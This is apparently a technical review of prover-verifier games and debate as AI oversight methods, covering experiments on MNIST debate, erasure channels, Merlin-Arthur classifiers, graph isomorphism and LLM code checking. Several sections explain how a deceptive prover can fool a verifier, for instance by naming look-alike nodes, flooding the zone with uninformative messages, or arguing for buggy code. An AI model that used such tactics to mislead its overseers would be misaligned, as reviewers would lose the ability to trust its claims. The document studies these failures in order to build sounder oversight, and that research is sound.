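However, the interaction can help even when the prover has nothing useful to say. The bound assumes that all nodes start alike, and it can fail when the verifier has a little extra information. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) shows that adding information about a small pattern to the test lets it separate the hexagon from the two triangles in one round. Triangles would work as the pattern, since every node in the two-triangle graph lies in one and no node in the hexagon does.

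Messages in the graph task point at nodes, and if the network receives a message as a mark on a node, the mark can have a similar effect. If one node is marked in the hexagon and one in the two triangles, the marked node's two neighbours are connected to each other in the triangles but not in the hexagon, and two rounds of colouring reveal this difference. This works whichever nodes are marked, so even a prover that picks nodes at random could help the verifier here.

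Hammond and Adam-Day's random-prover baseline deals with this problem because its score already includes any benefit from arbitrary marks. Any gain over that score has to come from the prover's choice of nodes. The baseline measures how much the verifier achieves with uninformative messages, whereas the calculated ceiling is a limit on what it can work out without any messages.

### A gap in depth only

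The prover's three additional layers let it detect differences that first appear in rounds three to five, but they don't guarantee that it can solve every pair. Kiefer and McKay (2020), in *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement*, prove that for every n ≥ 10, some graph with n nodes needs at least n − 2 rounds before its colouring settles. For ten nodes, that is at least eight rounds, and the prover has only five layers. It is unclear how many pairs in the dataset the prover can't solve.

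More importantly for language models, the prover's only advantage is that it runs more steps of the same calculation as the verifier. Both see the same two graphs. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish this kind of computational gap from an informational one, where the prover has information the verifier lacks, and they credit Kenton and colleagues (2024) with extending debate experiments on language models beyond purely informational gaps. A lawyer who checks an AI-drafted contract may face both gaps, because the system may also know of a court ruling that the lawyer has never read. Adding layers to the prover's graph network reproduces only the computational gap.

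A two-layer network also does the same amount of computation on every pair, which is why one can calculate its limit. But a human reviewer can spend another hour on a difficult program, run it on new inputs or ask a colleague, and a language model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Their solo performance depends on how much time and computation they get, so a baseline measured with one amount may understate what they could do with more.

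Depth also doesn't determine how easily a prover can mislead the verifier. Two verifiers with two layers each have the same limit on what they can do alone, but one may have learned to check the nodes that the prover points at, while the other accepts whatever it receives. Against a deceptive prover, the second could wrongly accept the 1,500 pairs that it would have recognised as non-isomorphic without help.

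## Small trained networks on other toy problems

A verifier may check what the prover sends or accept it without checking, depending on how the verifier was trained. Three experiments before the graph work explored this with small neural networks. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that the problems were very simple, but the experiments provided a way to test a trained verifier for soundness by keeping it fixed and building a new prover to fool it.

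### Debate over a hidden digit

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had two programs argue about a picture that the judge could not see. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A game went as follows:

1. Both debaters see the image. One names the correct digit and the other a wrong one.
2. They take turns revealing one pixel each, until the judge has four pixels (or six, in a longer version). Only pixels that belong to the handwriting count, and nobody can misreport them.
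3. The judge, a neural network, scores each digit on the basis of those pixels. The debater whose digit scores higher wins.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and kept it fixed during the debates. The debaters were not trained. Before each move, they ran 10,000 trial continuations of the game with full access to the judge's scores.

| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
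|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often the right digit won. In the variant where the liar names no digit, it wins if the judge scores any wrong digit highest, so it can change its plan halfway through.

For the last column, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any of them worked. The judge compares only two digits in each game, but if the pixels were the same in all nine games, getting all nine right would be just as hard as picking the right digit out of ten. The results improve because the honest debater can choose different pixels to refute each lie.

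The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for instance, was easy to pass off as an 8. An honest debater could refute this by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules don't let debaters point to blank pixels. So the protocol probably caused many of these errors.

These figures already reflect a determined attack, since the liar could search for the judge's weak points. However, the judge's only handicap was a lack of information, since it couldn't see the picture. The judge also never learned from debates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a verifier can learn to check a prover's claims.

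### A token that works as proof

Anil and colleagues studied that question with two tasks. The simpler one is the *binary erasure channel*, named after a communication line that either delivers a bit or erases it. The prover receives one bit and is trained to make the verifier answer "1", whatever the bit is. The verifier receives only the prover's message, which is one of 16 tokens. The prover can't send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1. The other 14 tokens are always available.

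Token 1 therefore proves that the bit is 1, much as a renaming that passes the check proves that two graphs are isomorphic. The verifier has to learn this.

If training rewards both networks for correct answers, they might settle on a private code, with token 5 for "the bit is 1" and token 9 for "the bit is 0". The verifier is then always right, and neither network can earn more reward by changing. But the code works only while the prover follows it. A new prover rewarded when the verifier answers "1" can send token 5 whatever the bit is.

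Now suppose the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "1", whatever the true bit, and starts by choosing at random among its available tokens. The verifier soon learns that token 1 appears only when the bit is 1, while token 5 is uninformative. When the bit is 1, the prover therefore does better with token 1 and uses it more often. Token 5 then comes mostly from cases where the bit is 0, so the verifier becomes less likely to answer "1" when it receives token 5, which strengthens the prover's incentive to use token 1. Eventually the verifier answers "1" only when it receives token 1.

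Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual method of training networks in small steps, reaches this result if the prover initially has some chance of choosing each available token. Their proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. In their experiment, the verifier found the right rule after about 400 steps.

### Who commits first

This process depends on the prover responding to the current verifier. A prover that must commit to a strategy first, and account for how the verifier will adapt, does better by sending nothing useful.

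The prover's loss is −log₂ of the probability that the verifier assigns to "1". If the prover commits to sending token 1 for a 1 and token 0 for a 0, the verifier learns to answer perfectly, so the prover's loss is zero when the bit is 1 and infinite when it is 0. If the prover commits to sending token 5 in both cases, the verifier can only assign a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is always 1. The second strategy gives the prover a lower average loss. Anil and colleagues call it "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

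Training favors one of the prover's strategies over the other because the loss is logarithmic. If the loss were the probability of rejection, both strategies would have an average loss of one half, and training would favor neither.

Another failure occurs if the verifier sees the problem before it chooses its strategy. It can then choose "always answer 1" when the answer is 1, and never needs to learn how to check anything. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders in which the prover and verifier can choose their strategies and the problem can appear. Under their restrictions on the verifier, an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound protocol only in the two orders where the verifier commits to its strategy first. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar result for a newer game in which the verifier also commits first.

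To save computation, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier and the prover in turn instead of training the verifier to anticipate the prover's best response. They then tested whether the verifier could withstand a prover that moved second.

### Finding the blue plus

Their other task, FindThePlus, uses images of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels. Each image contains one red or blue plus sign, three pixels wide and three high. The prover sees the whole image and always claims that the plus is blue. It sends the verifier a list of 32 numbers. The verifier looks at the image through four small windows, and the prover's message determines where they go.

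After training against a self-interested prover, the verifier treated the prover's message as a location and checked what was there. When the image contained a blue plus, the prover sent the plus's position, and the plus appeared at a consistent place in one of the windows. When the plus was red, the prover directed the verifier to the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

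A cooperative prover can encode the answer directly in the 32 numbers, for example by making the first number positive for blue and negative for red, so the verifier doesn't need to look.

Even training against a self-interested prover can produce a verifier that doesn't check the claim against the image. The prover's messages may happen to differ depending on whether the claim is true. If its numbers are slightly larger when the claim is false, for example, the verifier can reach perfect accuracy by looking only at their size and ignoring the image. Another prover would not have the same accidental pattern, so it could fool the verifier. High accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence of soundness.

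### Attacking a frozen verifier

To test whether a verifier really checks claims, Anil and colleagues froze it and attacked it in two ways. First, they kept training the prover against it for 500 steps. Second, they removed the prover network and optimised the messages directly, using L-BFGS, to raise the verifier's confidence in the prover's claim. The table shows the share of false claims that each verifier rejected.

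| Task | Attack | Trained against a self-interested prover | Trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Retrained prover | 100% | 0% |
| Erasure channel | Optimised messages | 100% | 0% |
| FindThePlus | Retrained prover | 100% | 0% |
| FindThePlus | Optimised messages | 99% | 0% |

All the verifiers still accepted every true claim. Anil and colleagues label these results "precision", which normally means the share of accepted claims that are true. But if half the claims are true, a verifier that accepts them all has a precision of 50%, not zero. Their captions also use "specificity", the share of false claims rejected, which fits the numbers.

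The zeros are conclusive, but the high scores warrant more caution. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues report results from the point in the best of four runs where it best resisted optimised messages. The results show that this kind of training can produce a robust verifier, but not how reliably it does so. Anil and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of a verifier without a prover, so we can't tell how much the prover helped.

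How often each network was updated also affected training. Updating the verifier more often helps keep it from ignoring the prover's messages early on. On the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues tried between one and 50 verifier updates for each prover update and found that five made training more consistent. On FindThePlus, one update each worked just as well and was faster. There they gave the prover more updates later in training, up to 15 at a time, once the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75% for 20 rounds. In their experience, updating the prover more often at this stage helps turn a nearly robust verifier into a fully robust one.

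They also trained the prover to solve the task before the game began, so that its first messages would contain some information about the answer. Training it for a hundred steps helped, but training it until it stopped improving made the results worse.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Private codes can also arise when a prover selects evidence from an image. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. Merlin, the cooperative prover, shows part of each picture to Arthur, the verifier. If Merlin shows sea for every boat and sky for every island, Arthur can always name the right class, although neither sea nor sky is evidence for either class.

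Morgana, the adversarial prover, can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then learns in training to answer "don't know" when it sees only sea or sky, so Merlin has to show the boat itself.

Wäldchen and colleagues want to guarantee that Merlin's evidence is informative, which they measure by *feature precision*. Merlin selects a feature from each image. Feature precision is the share of images containing that feature that belong to the same class as the original image, averaged over the original images. The patches of sea and sky have a feature precision of 50%.

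With complex images, a feature large enough to identify the class rarely appears twice, so one can't measure its precision directly. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound for problems with two classes:

feature precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s/B), where r = κ/α

Here ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's feature, and ε_s is how often Morgana makes Arthur name the wrong one. Each is the rate for the class where that error is larger, and both can be measured on test images. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on images that contain a feature Merlin could use.

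If the classes are equally large, both errors are 5%, and κ and α are 1, the guaranteed feature precision is 90%. If Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin (α = 0.1), the guarantee falls to about 60% for the same measured errors. A weak attacker makes the measured ε_s too low, and α corrects for this.

The remaining quantity, κ, describes how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. Suppose the first class has six images with one fruit each and one image with six fish. The second has six images with one fish each and one image with six fruits. Each individual fruit or fish appears in one image of each class, so its precision is 50%. But Arthur can treat fruit as a sign of the first class and fish as a sign of the second, and fail on only one image in seven. Without a correction for clustering (κ = 1), the formula would give a lower bound of 71% on precision, which is higher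 than the true value. With the correct value, κ = 6, the bound is 36%.

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Concept Verifier* that κ and α generally cannot be estimated from data. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that both are moderate, and they tested this assumption on pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. These images are simple enough for small features to recur. For example, one feature that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The measured precision was always above the bound they calculated. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but far too low when Merlin could show only a few.

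They also trained Arthur with Merlin alone, on five digits. Arthur made few errors even when Merlin could show only a few pixels, but the pixels were uninformative, which means the two had developed a private code. With Morgana present, Arthur made more errors as the number of pixels fell, because it could no longer rely on a code.

In another experiment, Arthur was trained on census records to accept only men. Merlin could show one fact about each person and was penalized for showing the person's sex. When training ignored Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could discriminate by sex without seeing it. When training took Morgana into account, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, about as good as guessing.

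Soundness scores are harder to interpret when Arthur can answer "don't know", because an abstention counts as a success against Morgana. Turan and colleagues applied the pixel-based method to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It achieved 96.3% soundness, but Arthur named the right class from Merlin's pixels only 15.3% of the time. In their own version, instead of selecting pixels, the provers select from a list of concepts that describe the image. This raised soundness to almost 100% and Arthur's accuracy with Merlin to 83.3%.

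### When an attack fails

A verifier can pass a frozen-verifier test because it is sound or because the attacker is weak. Wäldchen and colleagues encountered a weak attacker in their experiments. When Arthur, the verifier, was hard to fool, training the network for Morgana, the attacker, became unstable. If Arthur later became vulnerable, Morgana needed time to recover, and until then Arthur would have looked sounder than it was. They also tried a Morgana that searched each image separately for misleading pixels, and it could find such weaknesses immediately.

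A search can also miss false messages that the verifier would accept. Anil and colleagues used L-BFGS, which follows the slope of the verifier's score. Their search stopped where the slope was nearly flat, but such a message might exist elsewhere. They acknowledge that the verifier might accept incorrect proofs that are hard to find.

Wäldchen and colleagues construct an example in which such proofs exist but may be impractical to find. Every image in class A has k lit pixels whose values add up to a number s. For each of these images, class B contains one with the same k pixels lit, along with many others. Merlin shows the k lit pixels for class A, and any k + 1 lit pixels for class B. Arthur classifies every image correctly by checking the sum or counting the pixels. Yet the k pixels are no evidence for class A, because an image in class B contains them too.

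To fool Arthur about the class B image, Morgana would have to find pixels in it that add up to s. This is the *subset sum* problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. Arthur could therefore appear almost perfectly sound in a frozen-verifier test even though every image in class B contains a false proof.

On small enough problems, an experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by trying every message, so that the result doesn't depend on the strength of the attacker. In the erasure channel, the prover has 15 tokens to choose from when the bit is 0, so 15 trials are enough to determine whether the verifier is sound. The full census records contain 14 facts about each person, which gives 3,432 ways to show seven of them, and a program can try them all. The messages in FindThePlus consist of 32 numbers that vary continuously, so nobody can list them all.

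## The graph isomorphism experiment

Hammond and Adam-Day trained neural networks under four protocols (adp, debate, nip and mnip) to decide whether two small graphs are isomorphic. They trained on 8,000 pairs of graphs and tested on another 2,000, with 7 to 11 nodes in each graph. A two-layer verifier working alone can reach only about 65% accuracy on these graphs, so a much higher score would mean that the exchange with the prover had helped it.

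### Messages that name nodes

The players communicate only by naming nodes and can't give reasons. In nip, the verifier and the prover take turns naming nodes until the verifier accepts or rejects the claim that the graphs are isomorphic.

Each player is a neural network with three small "heads" that share one body. The body runs a graph network on both graphs, and a transformer layer then passes information between them. This produces a list of numbers for each node and another for the pair of graphs. The messaging head uses each node's numbers to score it, and the scores determine which node the player is likely to name. The decision head uses the pair's numbers to accept or reject. The value head uses the same numbers to predict the player's reward, and training requires this prediction.

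A message carries little information. Two graphs of 11 nodes have 22 nodes between them, so naming one node conveys at most 4.5 bits. Hammond and Adam-Day also describe the messages as pairs of nodes. If a message names one node in each graph, there are 121 possible messages, so each conveys at most 6.9 bits. A full renaming of 11 nodes takes about 25 bits, so the prover can't fit the standard proof of isomorphism into one message.

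### Training the players

Hammond and Adam-Day trained the players with independent PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. PPO compares the reward for a player's actions with the value head's prediction. It makes actions that did better than predicted more likely, and limits how much each update can change their probabilities. "Independent" means each player learns from its own rewards and treats the other players as part of its environment. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each protocol for 5,000 training steps from each of ten random starting points.

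Two features of this training matter for soundness. First, rewards lose 5% of their value with each step of delay. If every message counts as a step, a correct decision after ten messages is worth about 60% as much as an immediate one, so training favours short exchanges. Second, the convergence result for nip assumes that the prover learns much faster than the verifier, but Hammond and Adam-Day give a single learning rate, 0.003, and don't mention making the prover learn faster.

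### Only nip improved accuracy

The verifier became nearly perfect with nip but did not improve with adp, debate or mnip. Hammond and Adam-Day show the accuracies in charts and don't give exact percentages in the text. They did not include the Merlin-Arthur protocol in this comparison.

They write that nip verifiers learned to classify "valid instances" almost without error. They probably mean all pairs, since the chart they refer to shows accuracy on the test set. The phrase could also mean only the isomorphic pairs, but that result would be unimpressive, because a verifier can get all of those right by accepting everything. Near-perfect accuracy on all pairs is well above 65%, and also above the looser limit of 82.5% for a verifier that recognises individual graphs.

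In slides for the 2025 ICLR conference, Hammond and Adam-Day summarise the graph and code experiments together and say that their new protocols perform favourably. On graphs, this is true of nip but not of mnip, which is also new. They also say that training algorithms still need much progress, and the mnip result supports this. A verifier in mnip could ignore one prover and play nip with the other, so mnip can in principle do anything nip can, and its failure must come from training.

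### Larger verifiers and larger datasets

Hammond and Adam-Day also varied the number of layers in the nip verifier and their width (how many numbers the network keeps for each node). Only the larger verifiers could solve the task. Verifiers did better with a trained prover than with one that named nodes at random, and the difference was greatest for verifiers that couldn't solve the task alone but could after learning to interact.

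Adding layers raises the limit on what the verifier can compute alone, whereas adding width leaves that limit unchanged but may help the verifier get closer to it. A gain for a shallow verifier is therefore better evidence than a gain for a narrow one that the prover supplied something the verifier could not have computed. A narrow verifier might improve only because the interaction made the task easier to learn.

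Hammond and Adam-Day report that performance under the other three protocols does not change as the verifier gets deeper. If "performance" means accuracy, this is surprising, because a two-layer verifier should be able to beat a one-layer verifier by ten percentage points even without a prover. The verifiers would then have failed to learn what their layers allow, and the comparison would show how hard they were to train rather than how useful the protocols are. If "performance" means the gain over a random prover, the result shows only that the prover was no more useful to a shallow verifier than to a deep one.

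The accuracy of nip also depended heavily on the amount of training data. It jumped at 10,000 pairs, the size they used for the main experiment. They call this a phase transition but don't explain it. With fewer pairs, the verifier may be able to memorise the answers and so never need to question the prover. Or the two players may have to learn skills that depend on each other. A question is useless until the prover gives informative answers, and the prover has no reason to give them until the verifier uses them. Whatever the cause, nip needed enough labelled examples to succeed on this task, and a real oversight problem may not provide them.

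### Matching a node

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute nip's success to a simple strategy. The verifier names a random node in one graph, and the prover answers with a node in the other. If the two nodes are similar, the graphs are probably isomorphic.

For example, the verifier might name a node with three neighbours, one of which has no other connections. If the graphs are isomorphic, the renaming takes this node to one with the same surroundings, which the prover can name. If the graphs aren't isomorphic, there may be no such node. The verifier chooses the node, so the prover can't pick one that happens to have a good match.

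In adp, the verifier sends no messages, so it can't choose the node. The prover could still name a node in each graph and claim that they match, but it would choose the most convincing pair. Hammond and Adam-Day say that in debate and mnip, the strategy is harder to learn because there is more than one prover. They don't explain why, but it is probably because the provers make each other's rewards noisier. In mnip, both provers receive the same reward, so a prover that answers well may still lose because its partner's answer misled the verifier. In debate, one prover argues that the graphs are not isomorphic, and naming a node does little to support that claim.

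Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the differences mainly to the task and say that one should not expect the other protocols to do as well on it. The short messages are part of the reason, since an adp prover that could send a whole renaming would not need any questions. The experiment therefore shows that questions helped when each message could name only a node or two, not that they are necessary to prove isomorphism.

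### Limiting what the verifier learns

An honest answer to a node question also reveals part of the renaming. After enough questions, the verifier knows that the graphs are isomorphic and how to turn one into the other. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, by contrast, the verifier learns only whether the claim is true. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that such proofs could help prevent someone from copying a model by asking it many questions.

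Their protocol *zk-nip* adds two players to nip. One is a second verifier, which questions the prover to extract as much information as possible. The other is a simulator, which knows whether the graphs are isomorphic but can't talk to the prover. It tries to produce conversations that look like those between the prover and the second verifier. If it succeeds, the prover can't have revealed anything beyond the answer, since the simulator produced equivalent messages without the prover.

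The difference between real and simulated conversations is

½ × Σₘ |P(real conversation is m) − P(simulated conversation is m)|,

where the sum covers every possible conversation m. The result is 0 if the two are equally likely to produce each conversation and 1 if they never produce the same one. In theory, what counts is the largest difference for any pair of graphs. The prover loses reward in proportion to it, and a coefficient sets the size of the penalty.

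A larger penalty coefficient tended to go with a smaller average difference between the probabilities of real and simulated conversations. Hammond and Adam-Day describe the correlation as roughly negative and take it to suggest that the prover leaked less information. But a prover can also reduce leakage by being less helpful. They point out that a prover that always sends the same message reveals nothing, so their theory has the prover prioritize a valid proof over secrecy. Their result covers only leakage, so it doesn't show whether the verifier remained accurate as the penalty grew.

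### Why a single question is not enough

Hammond and Adam-Day don't analyse how node matching fares against a prover that lies as well as it can. The argument below, which is not in their paper, shows that the verifier gains nothing on the pairs where it needs help if it only checks whether two nodes look similar.

A hard pair is two non-isomorphic graphs that have the same number of nodes of each colour after two rounds of colouring. So whichever node the verifier names, the other graph contains a node with the same two-round colour. The two-layer graph network gives both nodes the same numbers, and the transformer layer can't separate them either. If the prover names that matching-colour node, the verifier can't tell it from a genuine match.

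Suppose the verifier receives a graph G₀ and a shuffled copy of it. It names a node u, and an honest prover returns the copy of u. Now suppose the second graph is G₁, the other graph in a hard pair. The verifier names u again, and a deceptive prover returns a look-alike. The verifier has the same numbers in both cases, so if it accepts 98% of such true claims, it also accepts 98% of such false ones.

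Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help. Because the colour counts agree, the prover can pair each node in one graph with its own node of the same colour in the other. It can then use this pairing to answer every such question without contradicting itself.

A node can lack a look-alike only if the colour counts differ, and then the verifier doesn't need to ask. In the earlier example of two six-node trees, three nodes in each tree have no look-alike in the other after two rounds of colouring. A question about a random node would expose a lie half the time, but a two-layer verifier can already tell the trees apart.

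This way of lying is also easy, because two rounds of colouring are enough to find a look-alike and the prover's network has five layers. The prover doesn't have to work out whether the graphs are isomorphic, since naming a look-alike works equally well when they are. Its answers then contain no information about which is the case, and the verifier can do no better than it could alone. Since the test accuracy was near-perfect, either the verifier did more than compare the colours of two nodes, or the prover had not learned to lie this well.

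### Marks on the named nodes

The verifier can do more if its graph network receives the earlier messages. The paper doesn't specify how messages enter the networks, but it describes a messaging head that scores each node using only the numbers the body has produced for that node. The prover's answer can therefore depend on the question only if the question has already entered the body. The simplest design would mark each named node before the graph network runs.

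Researchers have used similar additions to get round the limits of colouring. *Agent-based Graph Neural Networks* (2022) discusses earlier proposals to give nodes random features so that a network can identify them. The paper instead uses small neural agents that walk from node to node and can detect when they have gone round a loop.

In the earlier example, marking one node in each graph was enough to tell the hexagon from the two triangles, whichever nodes were marked. For that pair, a single question would therefore expose any lie.

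With larger loops, one question is not enough. The table compares a decagon with two separate pentagons after the verifier names a node in one graph and the prover answers with any node in the other.

| Position of node | Decagon | Two pentagons |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 1 | 1 |
| Next to the marked node | 2 | 2 |
| Two steps from the marked node | 2 | 2 |
| Farther away or not connected to it | 5 | 5 |

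Two rounds of colouring assign one colour to each row. The graphs have the same colour counts, so a two-layer verifier still can't distinguish them.

A second question can expose the lie. Suppose the nodes of one pentagon are A, B, C, D and E in order, A is already marked, and the verifier names C. A and C have a common neighbour, B, so the prover has to answer with a node two steps from the marked node in the decagon. But in the pentagon, C's other neighbour, D, is joined to E, which is also a neighbour of A. The decagon has no node in the position corresponding to D, because the longer path between its two marked nodes has eight steps. Two rounds of colouring reveal the difference.

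Whether the verifier catches a lie depends on which node it names second. If it names a node in the other pentagon, the prover can answer with the node opposite the first mark in the decagon, and the two marks are then too far apart for two rounds of colouring to show a difference. After the first mark, each graph has nine unmarked nodes. Naming any of four in the pentagons or eight in the decagon exposes the lie, so a verifier that picks its second node at random from these 18 catches even the best liar two times in three.

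### What additional questions can do

The Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game, a tool from mathematical logic, describes what repeated questions can achieve without any colouring. One player, Spoiler, tries to show that two graphs differ, while the other, Duplicator, tries to hide any difference. In each round, Spoiler picks a node in either graph and Duplicator answers with a node in the other. Duplicator loses if the chosen nodes don't correspond, for example if two nodes are joined in one graph but their counterparts in the other are not. In nip, the verifier plays Spoiler and the prover plays Duplicator.

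If the graphs are isomorphic, Duplicator can always win by following the renaming. If they aren't, Spoiler can win by naming every node in one of the graphs. Duplicator's answers then give a complete renaming, which must fail because the graphs aren't isomorphic. So 11 questions are always enough for graphs of up to 11 nodes. A verifier that asks them all and checks the connections is perfectly sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim.

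Spoiler often needs fewer questions. With the decagon and the pentagons, it can always win in four rounds but not in three:

1. Spoiler picks A in a pentagon, and Duplicator picks any node in the decagon.
2. Spoiler picks C. Duplicator has to pick a node that isn't joined to its first one.
3. If Duplicator's two nodes have no common neighbour, Spoiler picks B and wins. Otherwise, it picks D, which is joined to C but not to A, and Duplicator can only continue along the decagon.
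4. Spoiler picks E, which is joined to both D and A. No node in the decagon is joined to both of their counterparts, so Duplicator loses.

The verifier with marks needed only two questions because its layers also examine nodes that nobody has named.

Additional questions help only if the verifier can check how the named nodes are connected. They also make honest proofs harder, because the prover has to remember its earlier answers and keep them all consistent with a single renaming of the nodes. If two nodes look alike, it can't make a new choice between them for each question.

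Training may discourage the verifier from asking enough questions. Eleven questions and their answers make 22 messages, and if each counts as a step, the discount reduces the value of a correct decision to about a third. Hammond and Adam-Day chart how many rounds the players used during training but don't discuss the numbers or relate them to soundness. A verifier that usually stopped after one round would have to rely on what a single pair of marks can reveal, while one that used several rounds could have learned something closer to Spoiler's winning strategy.

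### A prover that lies badly

The test accuracy could also be high because the prover never learned to use look-alikes. When the graphs are isomorphic, it can succeed by finding the node that best matches across all five of its layers. If it does the same with a hard pair, it may find no exact match and name a node that even a two-layer verifier recognises as different. The verifier then learns to reject such answers and appears sound.

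The prover would do better to settle for a match that holds for only two rounds of colouring. Training encourages this, because the prover earns a reward for each wrongly accepted pair. But the verifier is changing at the same time, and 5,000 training steps may be too few for the prover to learn this strategy.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a sound verifier from one that faced a weak dishonest prover. Suppose the verifier accepts all isomorphic pairs and rejects the non-isomorphic pairs that it can recognise alone. If it also rejects a share x of the hard pairs, its accuracy is 0.65 + 0.35x. An accuracy of 95% would then mean that it rejects about 86% of the hard pairs. It might do this by checking connections, which would also work against other provers, or by detecting signs of lying specific to this prover.

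Hammond and Adam-Day measured accuracy on new graph pairs, but they used the prover that had trained alongside the verifier. Their comparison with a random prover shows that the trained prover's choice of nodes was useful, but it is little evidence about deception. They report no frozen-verifier test for the graph task.

Such a test could be exhaustive for short exchanges. If each message names one of up to 22 nodes and the verifier asks two questions, there are at most 22⁴ = 234,256 possible conversations about a pair. The test set contains about 1,000 non-isomorphic pairs, so the total is at most about 234 million conversations, which is manageable for networks this small. For each pair, a program could work out the prover's best answer to every question and calculate how often the verifier would accept the false claim. That would give the verifier's exact soundness error on the test pairs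 for exchanges of this length, regardless of how good the original prover was at lying.

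## The same protocols with language models checking code

Hammond and Adam-Day also tried their protocols on a second task, in which language models judge whether a Python program solves a programming problem. This is the closest available test of whether the graph results carry over, since the same researchers used the same protocols in both experiments. GPT-4o played the provers, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, played the verifier. Both models date from 2024 and much stronger ones now exist, so the accuracy figures are dated, but the ranking of the protocols is still worth comparing with the ranking for graphs.

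### A correct and a broken version of each program

The problems come from APPS, a collection of 10,000 coding problems with tests and human-written solutions. Hammond and Adam-Day asked GPT-4o-mini to plant a bug in a correct solution to each problem. The bug had to be as hard to spot as possible and make the program fail on only a small fraction of inputs. They kept the altered program if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test, and otherwise tried another solution. This gave them 4,877 problems with one correct and one broken program each, or 9,754 programs. They set aside a tenth for testing.

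The median bug changed only seven characters. In one example, a program labels the points of a network 1, 2 or 3 in a repeating cycle. One line of the broken version has a 5 instead of a 4, so the cycle runs to 4 before restarting.

The labels are less certain than those for graphs. APPS averages about 13 tests per problem, so a program labelled correct could still contain a rare flaw that no test triggers.

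The prover also has less opportunity to deceive than it might in practice. The prompt for nip (the protocol in which the verifier questions a single prover) instructs the prover to get the program accepted whether or not it is correct, but doesn't include whether there is a bug, or where. Although training rewards the prover for deception, a prover that misses the bug is in the same position as one that is honestly mistaken. A system that had planted the bug could steer the verifier away from the faulty line.

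### Questions in ordinary language

The nip verifier can ask a limited number of questions, and the prover answers each in at most 150 words. The prompt warns the verifier that the prover will argue for acceptance regardless of the truth, and that half of the programs contain a subtle bug.

In one conversation after training, the verifier asks whether the program gives the right output for a one-element list. The prover replies that the program includes the element and returns its value correctly. After four such questions, the verifier accepts.

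This answer is harder to check than one in the graph task, where the verifier can look at the connections of the node that the prover names. Here the verifier would have to work through the program on a one-element list, which it could have done without asking the prover. The prover could make checking easier by giving the value of every variable at each step, but it has no incentive to do so if the verifier accepts the answer without those values.

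### Training on successful conversations

Hammond and Adam-Day trained both models by *expert iteration*. The models held conversations about a batch of programs, and each model then learned to imitate the conversations that earned it a reward. For the verifier, these were the ones that ended in a correct verdict. Training took eight rounds, each with a tenth of the data. Every round started again from the original model and used all the successful conversations collected so far.

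Expert iteration discards failed conversations, so a model never learns directly from its mistakes the way it would with PPO. Hammond and Adam-Day list the lack of reinforcement learning on the code task as a limitation.

### An improvement of about 11%

Every protocol did modestly better than a solo verifier trained without a prover. The best were nip and mnip (which adds a second prover with the same goal), which improved accuracy by "around 11%". Hammond and Adam-Day don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the solo verifier were right 60% of the time, nip would be right 71% of the time on the first reading and about 67% on the second. With roughly 975 test programs, sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce either gain.

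Verifiers also did better with a prover before any training, at all three APPS difficulty levels, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on learning the protocol. It may not depend on the prover's greater ability either, because writing questions gives the verifier a chance to work through the code. Unlike the graph experiment, this one had no random prover to test this. Letting GPT-4o-mini question another copy of itself would provide a similar baseline.

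Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better soundness. Hammond and Adam-Day report that nip and mnip had a lower false negative rate than the other protocols and a high true positive rate. These rates give the same information, since a verifier that wrongly rejects 20% of correct programs accepts the other 80%. Neither measures how many broken programs the verifier accepts.

Two invented verifiers show why this matters:

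| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 40% | 70% |
| Broken programs accepted | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 70% |
| Share of accepted programs that are correct | 80% | 70% |

Verifier B is more accurate but accepts three times as many broken programs. Like A, the solo verifier in the experiment seldom accepted a program but was usually right when it did. Part of the 11% may therefore come from accepting more correct programs rather than catching more bugs.

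### Programs the verifier always gets wrong

Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time, as a practical substitute for the worst-case loss in their theory. Taking a majority vote over the ten runs would not fix these cases. Most protocols did significantly better than the solo verifier on this measure, and mnip did best.

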